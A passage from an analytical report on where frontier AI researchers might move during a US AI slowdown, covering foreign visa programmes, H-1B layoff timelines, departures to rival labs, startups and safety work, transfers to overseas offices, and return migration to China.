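| Canada's Global Talent Stream | Specialists with a job offer | About a month; roughly C$1,200, mostly paid by the employer | Separate application for permanent residence, often about six months; citizenship after three years in Canada |
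| UAE golden visa | Scientists, highly paid professionals and investors; no sponsor needed | Often a few weeks; around $1,000 | Renewable ten-year residence; citizenship only by nomination |
| Saudi premium residency (special talent) | Researchers, scientists and executives who meet a salary threshold | Weeks to months; 4,000 riyals (about $1,070) | Five years, renewable; can become permanent |

China's K visa began in October 2025. *Global Competition for Indian Talent and H1B Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites it as a reason for the United States to improve its own offer. But China has never made clear to what extent K visa holders may take ordinary jobs, and it has published no figures on how many AI researchers have used the visa.

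Britain's programme gives visas to a few thousand people a year, across all fields from physics to fashion. In January 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the government would reimburse visa fees for selected people in areas such as AI. Five years on the visa cost an adult about £5,900, or 1.5 per cent of one year's pay for someone earning £400,000, so reimbursement is unlikely to change a frontier researcher's mind.

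EU countries issued about 89,000 Blue Cards in 2023, more than three-quarters of them in Germany, and Indians were the largest group. Most recipients are ordinary graduates in engineering, software or medicine. The European Commission launched "Choose Europe" in May 2025 with €500 million for 2025 to 2027, but the programme funds research and does not create a new visa. In that year's European Research Council competition for senior scientists, the number of applicants based in the United States rose from about two dozen to just over 100. They came from every field, and many will have stayed in the United States.

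Canada made the most direct offer to people in the H-1B system. In July 2023 it opened 10,000 places for H-1B holders to apply for work permits of up to three years, with no job offer required. Applicants filled the quota within two days. The government promised another fast route for H-1B holders in its November 2025 budget, along with C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. Canada's drawback is a smaller job market with lower pay, according to Built In's *H-1B Policy Shifts Are Fueling a Global War for Tech Talent*.

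The Gulf programmes are large but not very selective. Dubai alone issued about 158,000 golden visas in 2023, and property investors can qualify. Saudi Arabia granted about 8,000 premium residencies in 2024. The UAE and Saudi Arabia don't appear to publish how many recipients are AI researchers, and neither do Britain, Canada or the EU, so the totals can't show whether any of these programmes has attracted people who train frontier models.

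### Whether such programmes move people or speed up moves

A researcher who has already accepted a job in London will apply for whichever visa is quickest, and the government will then count the move as a success for that visa. Finding out whether the visa caused the move requires comparing people who qualified for it with similar people who didn't, and few evaluations do this.

A Danish tax scheme from 1991 is the best-studied example of a government trying to attract highly paid foreigners. It taxed foreigners who earned above a threshold at a flat rate of about 30 per cent for up to three years. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2014) compared them with foreigners paid slightly less and found that the scheme roughly doubled the number above the threshold. So a government can attract high earners who would not otherwise have come, but Denmark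 did it with a tax cut worth far more than a visa fee.

*The Gravity of High-Skilled Migration Policies* (Czaika and Parsons, 2017) studied skilled migration to ten rich countries between 2000 and 2012. It found that points systems, which admit people for their qualifications, attracted more skilled migrants than systems that required a job offer. That favours programmes like Britain's Global Talent visa, which doesn't require a job offer. But the study covered skilled workers in general, and the requirement holds frontier researchers back less because they can get job offers much more easily than most skilled workers.

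The Canadian and German figures seem to reflect people using an available option more than people changing their plans. An H-1B holder could get a Canadian permit for a few hundred dollars as insurance against losing their job and never use it. Most of Germany's early Blue Card holders already lived in the country.

*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The New York Times, October 2026) reported that China had had limited success in recruiting them despite its new K visa and generous research grants. IANS drew a similar conclusion from the Carnegie count of conference authors. That count is a poor test of the visa, because authors submitted their papers in May 2025, five months before it existed. The count is better evidence about earlier grants and recruitment schemes, which seem to have brought very few American-trained foreigners to China.

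Some signs suggest that American rules push people out. After the $100,000 fee, an immigration lawyer in New York told the German broadcaster DW that Chinese clients were "very panicked" and looking at alternatives. Nearshore Americas' *H1B Impact* cites LinkedIn data, reported by Bloomberg, showing a 40 per cent rise in Indian professionals moving back to India as of 2025. It is hard to tell how many people that is without the starting number, and few are likely to be frontier researchers.

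An easier visa elsewhere probably matters little to someone with a secure job in San Francisco, but it could matter much more to someone who has just lost that job and has only weeks to find another country.

### An Indian engineer whose team closes

Suppose an engineer born in India trains models at a lab in San Francisco. Their H-1B runs until 2028, and they joined the EB-1 queue in June 2024, too late to file the final green card application under the July 2026 cut-off. The lab then closes their team.

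Large employers usually have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, during which the engineer stays on the payroll and can look for work. The grace period normally starts after the last day of paid employment, so a lab that gives full notice roughly doubles the time available.

On day 1 after the job ends, the engineer can stay in the country but can't work. The lab must tell the government that the job has ended and offer to pay for the journey home. If another US company files an H-1B petition for the engineer, they can start there at once, with no lottery and neither of the six-figure fees. The new job must be a specialist one but needn't involve frontier models, so a bank or a robotics company could hire them even if every leading lab had slowed. The visa rules would therefore push many people towards other American jobs before pushing them abroad.

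**Around day 14**, applications abroad become urgent. A Canadian employer that acts quickly might get the researcher a work permit by about day 45. A UK Global Talent visa could take until after day 60, though a London company with a sponsor licence can often get them a skilled worker visa in a few weeks. An Indian citizen needs no permission to return to India.

**Around day 45**

A new US employer needs about a week to get the Labor Department to approve the wage before it can file a petition, so an offer after about day 50 may be too late. An engineer without an offer can apply to become a visitor or to join a spouse's visa. Either application lets them stay while the government considers it, but a visitor can't work. According to Shen, officials can't decide a later H-1B petition until they have approved the change to visitor status.

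**By day 60**, an engineer with no application pending has to leave, or the government can begin deportation proceedings. They keep their place in the green card queue if the lab's petition was approved at least 180 days earlier. They could return on a new H-1B without entering the lottery again, but they would need a visa interview, and their employer might owe $100,000 if the courts had revived that fee by then.

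If DHS abolished the grace period, the engineer would have to leave immediately unless a new petition or another application was on file by the day their job ended. A US company that wanted to hire them after they left would have to wait for the petition, the visa and the journey back. Few foreign employers could arrange a visa in time, so many people would go to India first, even if they hoped to end up in London or Toronto.

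Some people leave even when they could stay. Tabla's *Trump’s H-1B Crackdown is Starting to Drive Tech Talent Back to India* describes Deepak, an Indian tech worker who lost a job in October and soon found another. After 15 years in the United States, Deepak still moved back to India the following May with a spouse and two children, because life in the US had become too uncertain.

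## Moves without leaving the US: rival labs, startups, safety work and leaving AI

A researcher who moves from one American AI company to another keeps the same home, friends and children's school. Most researchers who do this need no new type of visa. Anyone who would rather start a company is already close to the investors who fund AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture-capital firm that owns shares in OpenAI, has also backed two startups run by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. If a slowdown left some American employers free to train frontier models, most researchers who wanted to continue that work would probably go to them. The slowdown could then lose much of its effect even if no one moved to China.

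### Where people go when they leave a lab

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that 25 per cent of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, so these three American companies hired 60 per cent of them. But many DeepMind researchers work in London, and some probably joined those companies' offices there.

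Zeki also found that for each person who left in 2025, Meta hired 3, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A fast-growing company can have a high ratio even if many people leave. In recent years, research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 97 per cent a year at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. If both grew at those rates in 2025, about 21 people left OpenAI and 7 left Anthropic for every 100 on staff at the start of the year. Any estimate of how many people a slowdown would drive out has to subtract this ordinary turnover.

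With two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would have gained more specialists in language models and multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) than it lost. Zeki nevertheless described a net loss, because these specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included large cash offers, shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. That frustration is the most relevant to a slowdown at a single lab, because its researchers would have to watch competitors overtake them.

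Anthropic was already attracting its rivals' engineers in 2025. SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm with data on more than 650 million professionals, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely in the case of DeepMind. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

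Counts based on news reports cover far fewer people, most of them well known. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automated compilation, lists 41 direct moves between seven labs, including xAI, from January 2025 to 28 August 2026. Twenty-four were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* ends a day earlier but lists only 14 moves, so neither count is reliable enough to estimate how often people move.

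*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped job changes among AI workers in general, between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10 per cent of companies that attracted the most AI workers took 73 per cent of them in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. But the leading group changed quickly. In the United States, about 73 per cent of the companies at the centre of the network of AI job changes in one year were still there the next, compared with about 91 per cent for other kinds of work. A lab that stopped advancing while others carried on could therefore lose its place within a few years. The study doesn't show how many people went abroad, because it counted only moves between companies with headquarters in the same region.

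### Startups founded by former lab researchers

Former lab researchers have raised very large sums since 2024. The figures in this table come from announcements and press reports from the dates shown, and most of the companies have probably grown since.

| Company | Founders' former employers | Funding | Staff | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Mainly OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | About 20 in early 2025 | Safe superintelligence, with no earlier products |
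| Reflection AI (2024) | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in October 2025 | About 60 in October 2025 | Frontier models that anyone can download |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mainly OpenAI | $2 billion in July 2025 | About 30 at launch | Models that customers can adapt |
| Periodic Labs (2025) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million in September 2025 | More than 20 at launch | AI for experiments in physics and chemistry |
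| Humans& (2025) | Anthropic, xAI, Google, Stanford | $480 million in January 2026 | About 20 in January 2026 | AI that helps people work together |

Another group left Google DeepMind in August 2026, when its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that unusually many research-minded staff were starting companies and bringing friends with them. A team that leaves together is probably more useful to a new company than the same number of strangers, because much of the know-how behind a large training run is spread across several people.

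These startups are small. The staff figures in the table add up to about 150 people, less than 1 per cent of the number Zeki tracks. SignalFire (2026) found that early-stage startups across the technology industry were hiring only 4 per cent less than in 2019, but their teams were shrinking. Not every startup would suit a specialist in very large training runs. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI want to build frontier models, but Periodic Labs is working on a different problem.

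Computing power is a tighter limit than the funding suggests. Renting 50,000 advanced chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $1.1 billion a year, so $2 billion would pay for less than two years, with nothing left for salaries. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are about 400 times as large.

This may be why founders so often go back to large companies. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer, who left again for OpenAI less than two years later. Daniel Gross, the first chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, joined Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines lost six researchers to other labs, four of them to OpenAI, according to Keenable. They included its chief technology officer, Barret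 Zoph, who had worked at OpenAI before. Before joining Thinking Machines, another co-founder, John Schulman, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and left Anthropic the following February, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Foreign researchers can join someone else's startup more easily than they can found their own. Since January 2025, a company has been able to sponsor its majority owner for an H-1B, but the first approval lasts at most 18 months.

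### Which slowdowns would leave startups free

A startup would probably raise money more easily than it does now if one lab paused, or if labs slowed under an agreement the startup hadn't signed, because its investors would have a rare chance to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloud companies might also have spare chips to rent if the paused labs bought fewer.

A federal law on frontier training could cover startups, depending on how Congress defined its scope. A cap on the computing power used in any one training run would apply to both Google and a company with 20 employees. Legislators often prefer to regulate only companies above a certain revenue, to spare small businesses. A revenue threshold in a slowdown law would let a team of researchers resign from a large lab, raise $2 billion and legally continue the same work.

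### Researchers who stop building more capable models

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, giving up unvested shares. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic and was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon had worked on pretraining, expertise that a rival or foreign lab would pay for. Axios reported that Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which may have made resigning easier to afford. Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but expected competitive pressure to force it to cut corners.

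David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. Over three and a half years at the company, Robinson helped write its framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to.

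Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. Benton thought even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win.

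Of the three, only Coxon had been training frontier models. Public exits over safety are also rare but sometimes come in clusters. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who planned to move back to Britain and study poetry.

Coxon and Yoshua Bengio gave other researchers different advice. Coxon asked them to "call for different conditions", according to Fortune (2026), which they could do without resigning. In an open letter on 8 October, Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, urged those who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies, though he acknowledged that lab staff have information and resources that outsiders lack (Bengio, 2026). He wanted some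 of those who left to work for nonprofits such as LawZero, which he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero is in Montreal, so a researcher who moved there from San Francisco would also be leaving the United States.

### How many people safety work could take

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the AI safety field since 2022, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Both numbers have probably risen a good deal since. But if 5 per cent of the people Zeki tracks switched to technical safety research, they would number more than 1,000, well above McAleese's estimate for the whole technical field.

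Nonprofits couldn't absorb that many researchers quickly. LawZero is one of the best funded, with C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). If it spent half of that on staff over five years, at C$400,000 per person per year, it could employ about 75 people. Newcomers also need supervisors who know the field, who are harder to find than funding.

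US government institutes could hire even fewer researchers. Federal agencies generally hire only citizens, which excludes many of those most exposed to a slowdown, and most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000. Universities can sponsor foreign researchers without the H-1B lottery, but they have far less computing power than companies. Some researchers would accept this limit in exchange for the freedom to publish.

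Most new safety jobs would have to be in the labs themselves, which already have the chips and the models to study. Someone who moves to a safety team at the same lab keeps their visa, and their shares continue to vest. OpenAI has made such moves easier by merging its safety organisation into its research division. The Next Web reported the reasoning for the merger, that safety staff should have a say in a model from the start, and the objection that a team inside research has less power to delay a product. OpenAI also launched a fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers to do independent safety work.

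### Other industries and early retirement

A frontier researcher who leaves AI labs could work for many other American employers. In the network that Li and colleagues mapped for 2022, the ten most central US companies for AI workers included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. These companies would pay less than OpenAI, but a researcher who had already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares might accept that. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in 2025 to start an investment firm that backs AI safety research.

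Some researchers could stop working. Anthropic's stock-market listing gave hundreds of people enough money to retire once they can sell their shares. However, a researcher on an H-1B who retired would usually have to leave the US. Talent statistics could then record them as emigrants even though they had not helped any foreign lab.

### A pledge to stop together

A conditional pledge proposed in May 2026 would give researchers a way to stop capabilities work without resigning. Its precedent is a moratorium on mirror life (organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones), in which synthetic biologists agreed to halt research they had pioneered. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, so that signatories could see when they were close to the number that would trigger a halt.

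The plan counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as frontier labs. Chinese staff might find it harder to sign because of government scrutiny. One commenter estimated that labs they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need xAI's researchers too. The author hasn't worked out how to confirm that signatories work at a lab without risking their jobs, and has left running the project to others.

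New companies are another weakness. People who leave a lab are supposed to withdraw their pledge, and a startup formed after the signing would not be on the list. A few dozen researchers who didn't want to stop could raise money for one while everyone else was on leave.

### Whether researchers would leave for startups or stay

One prediction is that a slowdown would lead ambitious researchers to leave and start companies. Shazeer's first departure from Google supports this. According to 钛媒体, Google had refused to release a chatbot he built with Daniel De Freitas, so the two left and founded a company that would. Something similar may have happened at DeepMind, which began holding back some papers for six months and reorganised its work around Google's Gemini models. Hurd noted that DeepMind's hiring record worsened around the same time as the publication limits. In both cases, researchers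 were free to do the restricted work elsewhere.

A slowdown might instead keep cautious researchers in their jobs by giving them the conditions they had asked for. Coxon, Robinson and Benton all left companies they thought were moving too fast, and a slower pace would have answered at least part of their complaint. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI investor who said that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers. Curi also describes researchers who changed company policy without leaving. After some of them criticised a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million.

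But this evidence comes mostly from people willing to speak in public, and researchers who would hate a slowdown have less reason to speak up before one happens. A slowdown across every lab would also probably keep more of the cautious researchers in their jobs than a pause at one lab. Benton's colleagues worry that competitors will carry on if they stop, and a pause at one lab wouldn't remove that worry. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), wanted the labs to "coordinate to slow down the race".

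Concern about safety doesn't always keep people out of startups. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of such concerns, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, later founded Safe Superintelligence. Both companies set out to build very powerful AI more safely than OpenAI would. In a slowdown, someone with similar convictions might well decide that the safest course was to run the only company still training frontier models.

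Both predictions are probably right about different people, but a small share of researchers leaving to start companies could undermine a voluntary slowdown even if most stayed where they were. One per cent of the people Zeki tracks would be about 200, more than the combined early staff of all five startups in the table. The new companies would still need billions of dollars for chips, which investors would be most likely to provide if the leading labs had stopped.

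A law that covered startups would remove that option. Some ambitious researchers would move into fields the law didn't cover, such as robotics or AI for science, where Nolan reports that DeepMind is already gaining staff. The rest could accept slower work at home or look for a job abroad, and many would find it easiest to get one at an overseas office of their own lab.

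## Overseas offices of US labs

A researcher in San Francisco whose frontier work has stopped could probably move abroad most easily by transferring to their lab's London or Zurich office. They would keep their employer and their unvested shares. But the move helps only if the work can continue there, and many of the labs' foreign offices do little or no model research.

### Which offices do research

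Many of these offices exist to sell AI to businesses, support customers or deal with governments. The table separates them from the main research sites. It relies on company announcements and press reports, so it probably misses some small teams.

| Company | Main research sites abroad | Mainly sales, support or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | London (headquarters), Zurich, Paris, Toronto, Montreal, Tokyo, Bengaluru, Singapore | Google's own sales offices |
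| OpenAI | London, Zurich | Dublin, Paris, Brussels, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore, Delhi |
| Anthropic | London, Zurich | Dublin, Paris, Munich, Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru |
| Meta | Paris, London, Zurich, Montreal, Tel Aviv | Dublin, Singapore and many others |
| Microsoft | Beijing, Cambridge, London, Zurich, Vancouver, Bengaluru, Tokyo, Singapore | Offices in most large countries |

Companies seldom say how many people at a site do research. OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London in February 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Two months later, RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reported that the company had about 200 London staff in total, including sales, policy and customer support. Anthropic had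 more than 200 people there at the time, including about 60 safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Neither company seems to publish a figure for Zurich, though Anthropic calls its office there research-focused.

OpenAI's London researchers contributed to GPT-5.2 and the coding assistant Codex, and the company says they will "own key components" of its frontier research, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. OpenAI's new London office will have room for 544 people and Anthropic's for about 800, roughly 900 more in total than the two companies employed there in April. Sales staff will presumably fill many of those seats, but there would still be room for a few hundred researchers to move there.

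Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its Californian AI group, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, runs the combined lab from London. It employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Not all of them are researchers, but if a law applied only on US soil, Google would already have a large, experienced lab abroad, while OpenAI would have to build one around a few dozen people.

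### How a transfer works

Suppose a lab offers an engineer from India a transfer to London before it closes their team in San Francisco.

1. The lab's British company becomes the engineer's employer, under a contract that may include a non-compete clause. A lab with no company in the country would usually have to set one up first.
2. The British company sponsors a visa. Britain's Senior or Specialist Worker visa is for transfers within a multinational. Applicants need 12 months' service with the group unless they earn at least £73,900, and officials usually decide within three weeks. This visa doesn't lead to settlement, so the lab might prefer an ordinary Skilled Worker visa, which does.
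3. The lab gives the engineer access from London to the code, data and computing clusters they used before. The chips can stay in Texas or Iowa. Over a secure connection, the engineer can start a training run, watch its progress and stop it. Because London is eight hours ahead of San Francisco, they can also watch a run while the Californian staff sleep.
4. The engineer hands over any work that can't leave the United States. Classified government projects generally require American citizens with security clearance, working in approved buildings. Labs don't publish a list of what else they keep at home. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited sensitive information to staff who needed it and kept some of its technology on offline computers, which nobody could reach from another country.

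Canada's permit for transfers within a company normally requires the employee to have worked for the company for one of the previous three years. Switzerland admits only about 8,500 skilled workers a year from outside Europe, across all industries, so a French researcher could transfer to Zurich much more easily than an Indian one.

A transfer also makes it easier to return. Someone who has worked abroad for the same company for a year can come back to the United States on an L-1, a visa for transfers within a company. The L-1 has no annual quota or lottery, and neither of the six-figure H-1B fees applies to it. A researcher who joined a foreign employer would lose this option, so an overseas office may appeal most to people who expect the slowdown to end.

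### When a rule binds the parent company

Engineers in a US lab's London office still depend on the American parent for almost everything they need to do their work. If a law bound US companies worldwide, the parent could quickly stop its London staff's frontier work by closing their accounts on its computing clusters.

An episode in June 2026 nearly tested this. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released that week. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign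 Policy In Focus. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

The order restricted the use of finished models, not training, and lasted less than three weeks. But it would have affected an overseas office especially badly, because most of the staff there are probably foreign nationals. It applied equally to foreign nationals in the US, so an Indian engineer in San Francisco would have gained nothing by moving to London. An American who moved to London could have kept access if Anthropic had been able to distinguish its users by nationality.

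A narrower rule might let the office stay open but limit its remote access to clusters in the United States. OpenAI's London researchers would then need chips outside the United States, but the company paused its main data-centre project in Britain in April 2026, according to RTÉ. Google has data centres in several European countries, including Finland, the Netherlands and Belgium, though it doesn't publish how many AI chips each holds. Without a large cluster, an office could still prepare data, test small models and do some safety research, but specialists in very large training runs would have little reason to move there.

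### What companies did when they couldn't get H-1B visas

US companies have moved skilled jobs abroad when American rules limited their hiring at home. The economist Britta Glennon examined what US multinationals did between 2005 and 2013 when they couldn't hire as many H-1B workers as they wanted. Glennon matched the companies' visa paperwork to a compulsory government survey of their staff in each country, as the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025) explains.

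The study makes two comparisons. The first uses the 2004 drop in the annual limit on new H-1B workers, from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies that had relied heavily on the visa then added more staff abroad than similar companies that hadn't, and were more likely to start research and development in new countries, but they might have been expanding abroad anyway. The second comparison largely avoids this problem because it uses the lotteries by which the government chose among petitions in 2007 and 2008. Companies hired an average of 0.42 people abroad for each petition that lost.

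Much of the growth was in China, India and Canada, but probably for different reasons. Glennon told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that companies went to India and China to hire local talent. In Canada, they could hire the same people the United States had turned away.

A later study by Brinatti and Guo, which the Congressional Research Service also summarises, estimated that Canada received one extra application for permanent residence for every four H-1B refusals after the first Trump administration tightened the rules in 2017. A hundred refusals might therefore lead to about 25 applications, compared with about 42 jobs abroad in Glennon's study. Neither figure is the share of refused workers who moved.

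These results probably apply only partly to a few hundred elite researchers. A company that loses an ordinary programmer in the lottery can hire someone similar in Bengaluru. A lab can't easily replace someone who has spent three years learning why large training runs fail, so it would try much harder to move that same person, and the ratio could be well above 0.42. An office in India might also lack the internships that, as Fry and Glennon argue, let companies assess people whose foreign qualifications are hard to judge.

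Other differences suggest that a slowdown would move fewer jobs overseas than the visa lottery did. The lottery blocked new hires, whereas a slowdown would affect people who already have homes and families in the United States. Moving one researcher may also achieve little unless several teammates go too. A company that is refused a visa can still do the same work abroad, but in a slowdown it could do so only if the law didn't cover its overseas offices. Glennon's study is therefore most relevant to a law limited to US soil, and has almost no bearing on one that binds US companies worldwide.

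### Microsoft's offer to researchers in Beijing

Microsoft has already used an overseas office to move AI researchers out of China after political conditions there worsened. Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998, became one of the most influential AI labs in China. In 2015, four of its researchers published ResNet, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. Three of them later worked for Chinese companies, and the fourth joined Facebook.

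In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was seeking visas to move some of the best AI researchers at its Beijing lab to Vancouver. People at the lab described the plan as a response to tension between the United States and China, and as a way to stop Chinese companies from hiring the researchers. They thought 20 to 40 people might go, while someone close to Microsoft said fewer would move that year. Microsoft confirmed that it was opening a Vancouver lab, which would work with the Beijing lab and take staff from China and elsewhere.

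Vancouver was convenient because it is a few hours' drive from Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and the company had opened a software centre there in 2007, partly to keep skilled people who couldn't get US visas. In May 2024 Microsoft made a broader offer, asking 700 to 800 people in its Chinese cloud and AI operations to consider moving to countries including the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft said the move was optional and doesn't appear to have published how many accepted.

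So an employer with an office in a welcoming country can offer to move researchers there within months. But the first plan involved dozens of people at most, from a lab with a few hundred, and Microsoft kept the Beijing lab open. These researchers could also expect to do similar work in Canada, which a lab moving people out of California during a slowdown could promise only if the law allowed it.

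### OpenAI's Zurich office and the local job market

OpenAI opened its Zurich office in late 2024 with Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, all hired from Google DeepMind. The three had worked together on the Vision Transformer, an influential design for models that process images. Google had a large engineering site in Zurich, so OpenAI could hire an experienced team without asking anyone to move to California.

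About six months later, all three left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence project. OpenAI confirmed the departures, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. The team had now worked for three American companies within a year. Beyer said he would stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*.

All three employers were American, so a law binding US companies worldwide would have covered them. But foreign companies can hire from these offices too. Mistral's three founders had worked at the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta, and several people who built Meta's first Llama model joined them. Anthropic's new London office will be in the same district as Google DeepMind, Meta and two British AI companies, Synthesia and Wayve, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with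 New Office for 800 Employees* (2026).

An overseas office could help a slowing lab keep its researchers, or help local rivals hire them. If a law applied only on US soil, moving a researcher to London would keep their know-how inside the company but defeat part of the slowdown's purpose. If Congress later extended the law to American companies' foreign offices, the researcher would have to stop, but by then they would have settled in London with their family and met people at other labs there. A British or French company could then hire them without having to persuade them to emigrate. A lab that expects a wider law might keep more of its researchers by finding them other work in California.

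## Chinese employers and return migration to China

Congress could stop frontier work at an American lab's London office but not at a Chinese company's lab in Beijing. About 2 per cent of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who work in the United States seem to return to China in an ordinary year. But return has been rare while American labs trained the strongest models, and nobody has studied how it would change if a long slowdown ended that lead.

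### The 100 researchers Carnegie followed

The best study of who leaves is small, covering exactly 100 researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) went back to MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS authors from 2019 and followed those who had a first degree from China and were at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

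Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for US companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company group worked at seven large companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The company group most resembles lab staff, but it is small, and some of its members have probably never worked on a frontier model.

Because the study covers only 100 people, the true share who returned could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 18 per cent. The study also compares two dates, so someone who spent 2021 to 2023 in Beijing and then came back would count as having stayed. The yearly rate of return may now be higher than the six-year average suggests. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished, that China had offered very few chances to do leading AI research five or ten years earlier but offered lots by 2025.

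A figure from The Economist looks much worse for the United States. In a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, 28 per cent of the Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China, up from 12 per cent in 2019. But this compares different people at each date, and it includes those who went home as soon as they graduated. It also misses anyone who has stopped publishing, so it would leave out a graduate who joined OpenAI and never wrote another conference paper but could include one who became a professor at Tsinghua. The 28 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that someone at a US lab will leave.

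New graduates seem to leave faster than settled researchers. About 83 per cent of Chinese nationals with recent US doctorates in science and engineering are still in the United States after five years, down from more than 90 per cent in the early 2000s, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Not all of those who leave go to China. The figures in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* imply that China received roughly a fifth of the recent graduates, of all nationalities, who left the United States within five years.

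### The researchers behind DeepSeek

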